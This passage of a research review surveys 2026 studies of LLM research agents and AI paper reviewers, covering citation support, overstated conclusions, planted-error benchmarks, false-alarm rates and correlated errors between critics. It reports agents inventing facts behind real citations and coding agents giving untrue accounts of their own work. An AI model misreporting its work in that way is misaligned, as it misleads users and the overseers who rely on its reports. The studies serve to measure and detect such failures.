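A citation may link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited claims passed a check against the page. The check was strict, failing any claim that the page left uncertain. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant to cite.

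More searching made the models' cited sources less likely to support their claims. With a limit of two tool calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims were supported, but with a limit of 150, only 17% were. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed live and relevant throughout, so the drop came from what the models wrote about the pages.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) counted unsupported claims separately from claims that could not be checked. In investment reports by four research agents from 2025, 11% (OpenAI) to 34% (Grok) of the claims did not appear in the cited source. Another 3% to 13% could not be checked because the link was too general, led to a page that keeps changing or would not open.

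The newest measurements concern overreach, which means stating a conclusion more strongly than the evidence supports. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from reports written by research agents. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for evidence that contradicted or limited it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially stronger than its evidence. On one set of 65 research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may well be lower, because a human annotator who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's scores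 of 3 or more.

Research systems also differ widely in the quality of their evidence. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports out of 100 for the quality of their sources and how well those sources supported the claims. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 got 86, Claude Research with Opus 5 got 70 and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash got 46. These scores are not percentages of supported claims. The paper's automatic judge agreed with people less on evidence than on any other quality, matching their preference in 59% of 80 pairs of reports.

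### Claims that are false

Few studies measure whether the claims are true, because that requires looking beyond the cited pages, which may be outdated, disputed or selective. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check reports on their own fields and secretly mixed in test sentences whose accuracy was already known. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. Four in five of those sentences contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the errors.

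A report can also state the facts correctly but cite the wrong evidence for them. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), three models wrote reports on the contents of mobile phones. In one public case, all three included all 27 expected facts, but the validity of their citations differed substantially.

Huang and colleagues sort errors by the stage of work at which they arise. An agent may collect a wrong or irrelevant source, misread or wrongly combine what it has collected, or drop a qualification when it generalises. The stage doesn't show which agent in a team was responsible, so finding out requires comparing each agent's input with its output.

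### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues did this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026). They studied AI-Q (from Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a public test of research reports in May 2026. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them.

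The usual citation test compares the finished report with the original pages. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's sentences with the text it received, which they assume is correct, so an agent that faithfully repeats a false note passes.

In one example, an AI-Q researcher writes that the US business of the accounting firm PwC will invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cites a PwC press release. GPT-5 mini carries out the checks, first copying out every passage in the researcher's inputs that supports the sentence. Ordinary code then confirms that the passages occur there.

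| Check | Result for the PwC sentence | Label if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do the passages together support the whole sentence? | Yes. The press release has the $1 billion, and two other documents have the 0.5% | Hallucination |
| Do they still support it without any passage that lacks a source? | Yes. All the passages have sources | Reliance on uncited input |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Yes, the press release | Uncited output |
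| Do passages from the cited source alone support it? | No. The press release does not have the 0.5% | Insufficient citations |

The order of the checks matters because each sentence gets the label of the first one it fails. The PwC sentence gets "insufficient citations". The researcher had a basis for the percentage, but a reader who opens the press release will not find it.

To trace an error in a finished report, Hirsch and colleagues first find a sentence that its cited pages do not support. They run the checks on the orchestrator, and if it passes, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeat the checks there. In one AI-Q report, this led back to the search tool. The tool's answer about the US Space Force included a commitment to share tracking data that appeared in none of the pages it had retrieved. The researcher repeated the commitment in its note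 and attached the addresses of real articles. The orchestrator summarised the note correctly, so the final report cited real articles for an invented claim.

In another case, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes in the size of a computer cluster, including commands that don't exist. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about "scheduled bounds", which would have been much harder for a critic to fault than the false commands.

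To test the method, Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators agreed well (kappa 0.71), and the automatic label matched their final one for 76% of sentences (kappa 0.62). That is good enough to compare agents whose error rates are far apart, but about one label in four is open to dispute, and nobody checked the labels for the other two systems.

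### One page or several

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences or snippets per agent for each of 20 research questions. The table shows the share of these that contained an error, with each figure based on 110 to 200 items.

| Work | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Answer combining several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
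| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few errors, while those that combined several pages usually made many. This could be partly because an agent with one page can't mix up its sources. But most of the researchers' errors were hallucinations (79% in AI-Q and 92% in MS-Agent). More than half of the sentences sampled from AI-Q's researchers therefore went beyond anything the researchers had read.

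These rates reflect the models as well as the roles, because the systems gave different roles to models of different strength. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as researcher. MS-Agent used GPT-5 as orchestrator, GPT-5 mini as researcher and reporter, and GPT-5 nano to summarise pages. A stronger researcher might have made far fewer errors, and all these models are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

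TrajectoryKit used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, so it offers the best clue to how the task itself affects the error rate. The rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the final report. Combining sources seems to be harder than summarising one, at least for a weak model. The orchestrators in the other two systems also combined material from many sources but did much better, which suggests that a strong model can overcome much of the difficulty.

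### Errors in the finished reports

Citation recall in the finished reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator, 14.8% at a researcher and 0.4% at the search tool. Hallucinations made up about 31% of all the errors and almost the same share of the orchestrator's errors. The rest of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, mostly sentences with no citation.

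AI-Q's researchers had the highest error rate in the system but were blamed for few of the errors in the final report, partly because many of their sentences never reach it. The method also traces each error backwards and stops at the first faulty agent it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors that a better orchestrator could have avoided or at least cited properly, and it isn't evidence that the researchers' notes were sound.

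In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the final errors arose at the orchestrator and 47.4% at the reporter. Nearly all of the orchestrator's errors were in citations. Some reports cited notes by internal codes, such as "02e74b", which mean nothing to a reader. A script could replace each code with the address of the source. TrajectoryKit had a worse problem, since 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attributed invented, precise statistics to real sources.

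### Replacing summaries with original snippets

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two repairs to AI-Q separately, using 50 questions. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions forbidding uncited information. The other removed the researcher agents' summaries and left the orchestrator with the original snippets from the pages those agents cited. In the table, citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and the values after ± are standard errors.

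| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Uncited information forbidden | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| Snippets instead of summaries | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |

Each repair raised recall by about five points without a clear loss of quality. The gains are small next to the standard errors, and Hirsch and colleagues report no question-by-question test of the differences, so chance could explain them. The original system's recall was 58.7% on the earlier 20 questions and 64.5% on all 50, a change as large as the gain from either repair.

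The snippet repair gave the orchestrator nothing new to read, because each researcher's summary in the original system already came with the snippets attached. As the data processing argument implies, an ideal reader could have ignored the summaries. If the gain is real, the orchestrator relied on the summaries even though it also had the snippets, which were better evidence.

Forbidding uncited information mostly fixed missing citations, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Its other citation errors made up a larger share than before, so some sentences may merely have gained a citation that did not fully support them. Recall also doesn't measure what a report leaves out, so a writer can improve it by dropping hard-to-cite claims, including ones the reader needs.

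### How much of a source to pass on

A snippet keeps the source's wording but can leave out the sentence that qualifies it. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-4B, different amounts of text from each retrieved source while it wrote 63 short reports. The cited sources supported 45% of its claims with 400 characters per source, 55% with 800 and 58% with 1,500. Another small model did the scoring. Chaganti also cites earlier work in which longer extracts made citations worse, so the best length probably depends on the model.

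Larger models also write from very little text. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited pages, instructions to match the strength of each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions across 61 questions that were still materially too strong.

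| What the model received | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full text | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two changes together did far more than either did alone. A model can't report a limitation that is missing from its input, and it may still leave out one that is there. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives another example of the second problem. Models received a set of papers and had to judge whether earlier research had already answered a question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper came close to answering it.

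### What a research note should contain

These results favour notes that separate quotation from interpretation. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that every important claim should link to a specific passage, and that the link should record whether the passage supports or contradicts the claim. A citation alone is less reliable because, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a model can attach one to a statement that came from somewhere else.

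A note that quotes a number also has to state what the number measures. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether a reported number occurred anywhere in an agent's files, the test accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that the agent had taken from the wrong place.

For the invented trial in Merrowby, a note on these lines might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
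| Source | Web address of the town's page and the date of reading | A citation that leads nowhere |
| Exact words | "Pupils slept 24 minutes longer on school nights." | An altered or invented finding |
| What the number measures | Sleep diaries of 212 pupils at two schools, spring 2024 | The 42 minutes from another trial, or "teenagers" in general |
| Limits and contrary findings | "Their marks did not change." | Silence about the marks |
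| Researcher's comment | Pupils may misreport their sleep (own inference, no source) | An uncited opinion that turns into a fact |

The researcher should write a separate note for each page and leave the writer to combine them. Nobody has tested this form as a whole, and the fourth field still depends on the researcher to notice what matters, so the writer should be able to open the page when a claim is important. Longer notes take up more of the writer's context window, but fifty passages of 1,500 characters come to only about 19,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the 200,000 that Anthropic's research system allowed in 2025.

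## Do critics find factual errors in drafts?

Some errors will reach the draft however good the notes are, and the critic has to find them. Nobody can measure what share it finds in an ordinary draft, because nobody has a complete list of the errors. Researchers therefore plant known errors in a finished text and count how many the critic reports. Suppose someone takes a correct report on Merrowby, changes the 24 minutes to 42, deletes the sentence about the marks and swaps two citations. A critic that reports only the changed number has a detection rate of one in three.

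Nearly all these experiments test critics, called reviewers, on scientific papers. In the main tests of 2026, the best reviewers found 70% to 80% of the planted errors and the worst found almost none. How much these figures mean depends on the errors and the scoring.

### Weaknesses of the method

Models usually write the planted errors, and some of these may not be errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

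Other planted errors may be too easy to spot. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had people rate 50 contradictions that a model had written into papers. They judged that 34% of the contradictions did not flow from the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer could notice that a sentence doesn't fit without understanding the mistake. The errors a model writes may also tend to be the kinds that models detect.

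The experimenter also chooses the mix of errors. Litvak drew errors evenly from many categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. A reviewer that catches many of the test errors may still catch few in a real draft, if most of that draft's errors are of a kind it tends to miss.

Another model usually then decides whether a vague comment, such as "the sleep figures look inconsistent", counts as finding the 42. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person repeat 132 of these decisions for one paper without seeing the models' verdicts. The person agreed with the models on 127 and rejected detections that the models had credited in the other five. The judge that Teo and colleagues used made the opposite mistake, recognising only 86.8% of the contradictions their reviewer had correctly found. Both kinds of error are small compared with the differences between reviewers.

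### 357 errors in thirty papers

Zubeldia and colleagues published the most detailed of these tests in November 2026. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent to be in the training data of the models they tested. They made three copies of each paper and gave each copy one citation error, one wrong number, one mathematical error and one general error, such as a contradiction between sections. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total instead of 360.

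| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A quoted 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A condition on the cited result disappears | The cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Number | The abstract has 0.35, the body 0.34 | A sample of 290,000 becomes 29,000 in one place | Two parts of a whole are 40% and 75% |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | An added term has the wrong units |
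| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The text relies on checks that the paper never reports | The abstract contradicts the body |

Twelve reviewers read the copies. Six were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working in a single call without tools, once with a short prompt asking for a referee's report and once with nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. Two more were Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, with the same two prompts and the ability to run code and fetch papers. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, divides the long instructions among specialist agents and uses models from three companies. The remaining three were publicly available reviewers, two of them small open models trained to review papers. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each reviewer found.

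| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Machine learning, all errors | Astrophysics, citations | Machine learning, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3 | 81.1 | 18.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3 | 72.2 | 20.9 | 57.8 |
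| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3 | 51.1 | 11.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7 | 43.9 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8 | 34.4 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields. The long instructions narrowed the gap by helping the weaker models. They tripled Gemini's total in astrophysics but added less than a point to GPT-5.5's. They more than doubled Claude Code's total in both fields, with the model and tools unchanged.

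Much of this benefit came from naming the kinds of error to look for. Zubeldia and colleagues also wrote a 471-word prompt that did little more than list them. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, which were not statistically distinguishable from Skepthical's totals. On total detection, then, Skepthical's team of specialist critics gained little over one strong model with a good checklist. In astrophysics, Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single call with the 471-word prompt cost $0.55 on average and took about two minutes.

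### Opening the cited papers

In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest type to find. Excluding the two small open models, reviewers found on average 8.7% of the subtle ones and 24.3% of the blatant ones, in which the citing sentence reversed the source's conclusion or gave it the wrong topic.

Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other eleven found more than 26.7%. Its citation agents pick out the most important statements that rely on a source and download the cited papers. A model then compares each statement with the paper and is instructed to use nothing else. Claude Code could also have fetched the papers, but the records of its runs contain no case in which it did. A designer who wants a critic to check sources should therefore make the check compulsory, because a critic that merely has access to the sources may never open them.

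Skepthical lost its lead in machine learning. Its detection rate rose only from 46.7% in astrophysics to 53.3%, while the rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code with the long prompt rose to between 57.8% and 60.0%. One reason is that someone who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the source (a famous method credited to the wrong paper, for example), but only four of the 45 in astrophysics. This explains only about a quarter of the single models' gain. They also found more of the errors that do require the source, probably because they knew the machine-learning literature better, and retrieval helps less when the critic's model already knows the source.

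The evidence that retrieval helps is weaker than the 20-point lead suggests. Skepthical found 21 of the 45 citation errors in astrophysics, but only 11 of those 21 appear in the section written by its citation agents. That is about as many as the 12 that Claude Code found without opening any cited paper. Most of the errors the citation agents missed were in statements they had never selected to check. Skepthical checks at most 13 statements per paper to limit cost, so a critic that checked every citation might do considerably better.

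### Running code

Code helped find errors that a calculation can expose. In astrophysics papers, Claude Code with the long prompt found 91.1% of the wrong numbers and 71.4% of the mathematical errors. Without tools, the same model and prompt found 79.1% and 55.0%. Tools made no clear difference in machine learning papers, which contained less to calculate.

As with retrieval, access to tools was not enough. With the short prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the plain model did in a single call. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts during the astrophysics reviews.

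In Skepthical, the specialist agents for numbers found 27 of the 36 wrong numbers it caught in astrophysics papers. The specialist agents for mathematics found only seven of the 31 mathematical errors, and agents reading the whole paper found the rest. Skepthical's number checks cover totals, percentages and repeated figures, which most reports contain even though they have few equations. Two models from different companies must extract the same figure and quote the passage around it before ordinary code does the arithmetic.

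### Errors of omission

Calculation doesn't help critics notice that a sentence is missing. The first errors Litvak planted in ten psychology papers were so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made the next set subtler, often by deleting text. Of the final 100 errors, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort found 71, the most of any system, and Reviewer3, a commercial product, found the fewest, 30. Different systems missed different errors, so together they found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions.

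In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. None of the systems pointed out that this information was missing, although without it a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

A reviewer has to know what a draft should contain to notice an omission. A list of facts that every account of a trial must give might help, but Litvak did not test one.

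### Why other benchmarks report lower rates

In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported a best result almost identical to Litvak's. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, ranging from genomics to econometrics. GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors when it ran in OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary, and 59.8% with a single prompt.

Two other studies from the same summer report far lower rates. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested reviewers on 115 papers from a dataset by Dycke and Gurevych, who had altered a finding, a result or a conclusion in each. The best reviewer found 27% of the errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, and the two models tested found 12.1% of them.

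Much of the gap comes from differences between the models. Fang and colleagues' best reviewer was an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task, and the next best, at 21%, used a much larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B. Alharbi tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both already old. When Nguyen and colleagues changed only the model in OpenAIReview, replacing GPT-5.5 with the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, detection fell from 71.6% to 33.0% on the same papers.

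Measured detection rates also depend on the prompt and the scoring. Alharbi's ordinary prompt asked for a standard review, and adding an instruction to cross-check the paper raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Fang and colleagues counted an error as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. Their reviewer keeps a log as it reads, and some of the planted errors appeared in the log but not in the final review. A designer could recover such errors by passing on the log with the review.

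Detection also depends on the type of error. In OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of the flaws in experiments and 83.3% of the false claims, but only 47.3% of the small changes to formulas and values. In Alharbi's test, Pixtral-Large found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model ever noticed a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Giving the models the papers' figures lowered detection further. When the models did not receive the figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway.

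Teo and colleagues, who work with the company Sakana AI, tested in October whether reviewers at least find the errors that matter most. They mapped which statements in a paper support which others, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Their reviewer runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads the paper three times before judging it. It found more than 70% of the contradictions of a main claim, counting an error as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. Detection generally fell as the errors moved further from the main claims. This is encouraging, though a paper usually repeats its main claims, which gives a reviewer more chances to notice a conflict with them.

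### Real mistakes

Teo and colleagues also tested their reviewer on papers that the authors had withdrawn from a preprint archive because of a mistake, and compared each review with the authors' explanation. The reviewer identified the same mistake in 16.1% of the papers, and the same or a similar problem in 26.1%. The other reviewers they tested did so in at most 9.0% and 18.5%, respectively.

The drop from 70% has several possible causes. Planted contradictions may be easier to find than natural mistakes, because the correct statement is still somewhere else in the paper, whereas a reviewer has to work out for itself that a proof fails. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewer was designed for machine learning. Some explanations were too vague to match, such as one that mentioned only a flaw in "Lemma 9". Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025,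 and a current model might do much better. Even so, finding 70% of planted errors does not show that a critic will find 70% of the errors a draft already contains.

### How many flags are false

A critic that flagged every sentence would catch every error, so a critic's false alarms matter as much as its detection rate. Researchers measure false alarms either as the share of correct claims that the critic flags or as the share of its flags that are false, and the two are easy to confuse.

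Suppose a draft makes 200 claims and ten of them are wrong. The critic detects 60% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the sound ones. It then raises 6 true flags and, since 190 claims are sound, an average of 9.5 false ones. Only one sound claim in twenty gets a flag, yet 61% of the flags are false, and four errors stay in the draft. In general, with N claims of which W are wrong, a detection rate d and a share f of sound claims flagged:

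share of flags that are false = f(N − W) ÷ [dW + f(N − W)]

The same critic looks much better when the draft is worse:

| Draft | Wrong claims | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 of 200 | 6 | 9.5 | 61% |
| Poor | 60 of 200 | 36 | 7 | 16% |

The critic would have to flag no more than about 0.35% of the sound claims in the good draft for only a tenth of its flags on that draft to be false.

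Zubeldia and colleagues measured the share of flags that were false in the copies where they had planted no errors. For Skepthical, it was 2.8% of 106 flags in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 in machine learning. In astrophysics, every reviewer except the two small open models stayed below 9%. In machine learning, the single models with the long prompt had rates of 11.5% to 22.7%. Zubeldia and colleagues did not count the sound claims in each paper, so we cannot convert these figures into a rate comparable to the 5% in the example.

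The low shares also depend on the definition of a false alarm. Only clearly false flags counted, after a model had set aside any objection the reviewer had made tentatively. The unaltered papers had faults of their own, and the judges classed most flags as real issues or as ambiguous. The models that judged the general flags often disagreed with one another, and no person checked their verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags and may have favoured Skepthical. The real shares could therefore be higher.

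False alarms were concentrated among the mathematical flags. Across the stronger reviewers, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general flags. Prompts also made a difference, as GPT-5.5's results show.

| Prompt for GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics, errors found | Astrophysics, flags that are false | Machine learning, errors found | Machine learning, flags that are false |
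|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (27 words) | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Checklist (471 words) | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| Long (5,946 words) | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |

A checklist raised GPT-5.5's error detection to Skepthical's level, but it also doubled the share of GPT-5.5's flags that were false. Skepthical's advantage therefore seems to lie more in the accuracy of its flags than in the number of errors it finds.

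Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the number of comments gives an idea of how much there was to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors, or about seven comments per error. Reviewer3 made 125 comments and found 30, or about four per error. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since these papers also had faults that nobody planted.

Users of a public version of OpenAIReview voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments, 407 in favour and 283 against. Nguyen and colleagues had a model sort the rejected comments by the likely reason for rejection. It classed 38.5% as false alarms, 17.3% as trivial and 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed. These percentages cover only the rejected comments, and users voted on so few comments that the share of false alarms among all of them remains unknown.

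### Checking the critic's own claims

A critic can also misstate what a draft says. One reviewer complained that the authors had tested their method only on a model nobody else could use, although the paper also reported a test on a public one. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,267 comments by human and AI reviewers on 217 papers, with labels based on expert judgements. Of all comments, including praise and summaries, 4.8% misstated the paper in language technology and 2.5% did in the natural sciences. These figures exclude objections that describe the paper correctly but are mistaken for another reason.

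Another model is poor at filtering out false comments. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the paper and one comment at a time and had it estimate how likely the comment was to be correct. When they paired false comments with true ones, GPT-5.5 had given the false comment the lower estimate in 63% to 68% of pairs, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. Without reasoning, it did no better than guessing on the language-technology comments.

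Their own method, PremiseCheck, has a model that hasn't seen the paper rewrite the comment as explicit statements. For instance, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that they didn't. A cheaper model then checks each statement against the paper, and the comment gets the score of its weakest statement. This was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 at roughly half the cost, but it still misses many false comments.

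### From scientific papers to other reports

Scientific papers are unusually easy for a critic to check because the abstract repeats the results, the tables repeat numbers from the text, and the methods section describes what the conclusions rest on. Many planted errors contradict something else in the same paper. A report by research agents may mention a fact only once, with a link. For such reports, the citation results are a better guide than the totals, and the astrophysics results are a better guide than the machine learning ones. The Merrowby trial isn't in any model's training data, so a critic has to open the town's page to check it.

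Critics do much better when they can compare each claim with a record of the work behind it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. When they corrupted claims in its research and gave an auditing agent the full record, the agent found nearly all the planted errors and raised few false alarms (an F1 score of 96.5%). People who could question an auditing agent reported planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code. The first group had both an AI assistant and a fuller record, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. ScientistCrew's auditors, which also had the underlying evidence, caught all eleven errors planted in one paper.

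This also works on errors that nobody planted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 435 coding agents' reports on their own work. In 37% of them, at least one claim was untrue. One agent said its list had "infinite scroll", but its saved code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. A purpose-built detector found 87% of the untrue claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. A simpler baseline found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. These results are far better than those for withdrawn papers, but checking a claim against saved code is much easier than finding a flaw in a proof.

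Reports by research agents probably fall between these cases. Their sources are usually available, as the coding agents' files were, but a critic still has to judge whether a page supports a broad claim. The reports also tend to contain more unsupported claims than a finished paper, which raises the share of a critic's flags that are correct. Nobody has run a planted-error test of this size on ordinary reports with web sources.

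The strongest reviewers in the planted-error benchmarks ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the best available in December 2026. Newer models will probably find more errors, but an upgrade doesn't guarantee it. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 found 59. The difference may be chance, but Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments, 227 against 310. Anyone who replaces a critic's model can test the new one by planting a few dozen errors in reports of the kind it will check.

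## Does a second agent give a second check?

A critic helps only to the extent that it catches errors the writer missed, and adding another critic helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Litvak's reviewers together found 93 of 100 planted errors, far more than the best of them found alone, but they were separate systems. Agents in one team often run on the same model, read the same notes and follow similar instructions, so their mistakes may overlap much more.

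### What a second critic adds

Suppose critic A misses a share m₁ of the errors in a draft and critic B misses a share m₂. The chance that both miss a given error is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if B is equally likely to miss the errors A missed and the errors A caught, and positive if both tend to miss the same errors. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance is P(both miss) − m₁m₂, and the standard deviations are √[m₁(1 − m₁)] and √[m₂(1 − m₂)].

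Suppose A misses 29% of errors and B misses 40%, which would be good results in the planted-error tests. Out of 100 errors, A leaves 29 for B to find.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Errors that only B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 17.4 |
| 0.25 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 22.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.78 | 29.0 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 nearly doubles the number of errors that both critics miss and cuts B's contribution by almost two thirds. With these miss rates, the correlation can't go above 0.78. At that point B misses every error that A misses, but it still costs as much to run and still raises its own false alarms.

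Designers can measure the correlation between their own critics' misses by planting errors. If critic A misses 29 of 100 planted errors, critic B misses 40, and both miss the same 20, the correlation is (0.20 − 0.116) ÷ 0.222, or about 0.38.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

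These figures matter for a writer and its critic. If the writer gives a wrong date from memory, the critic will object if its model has learnt a different date, even another wrong one, but will accept it if its model has learnt the same date.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than pairs from different companies, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more wrong answers in common, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

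Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The corrected measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

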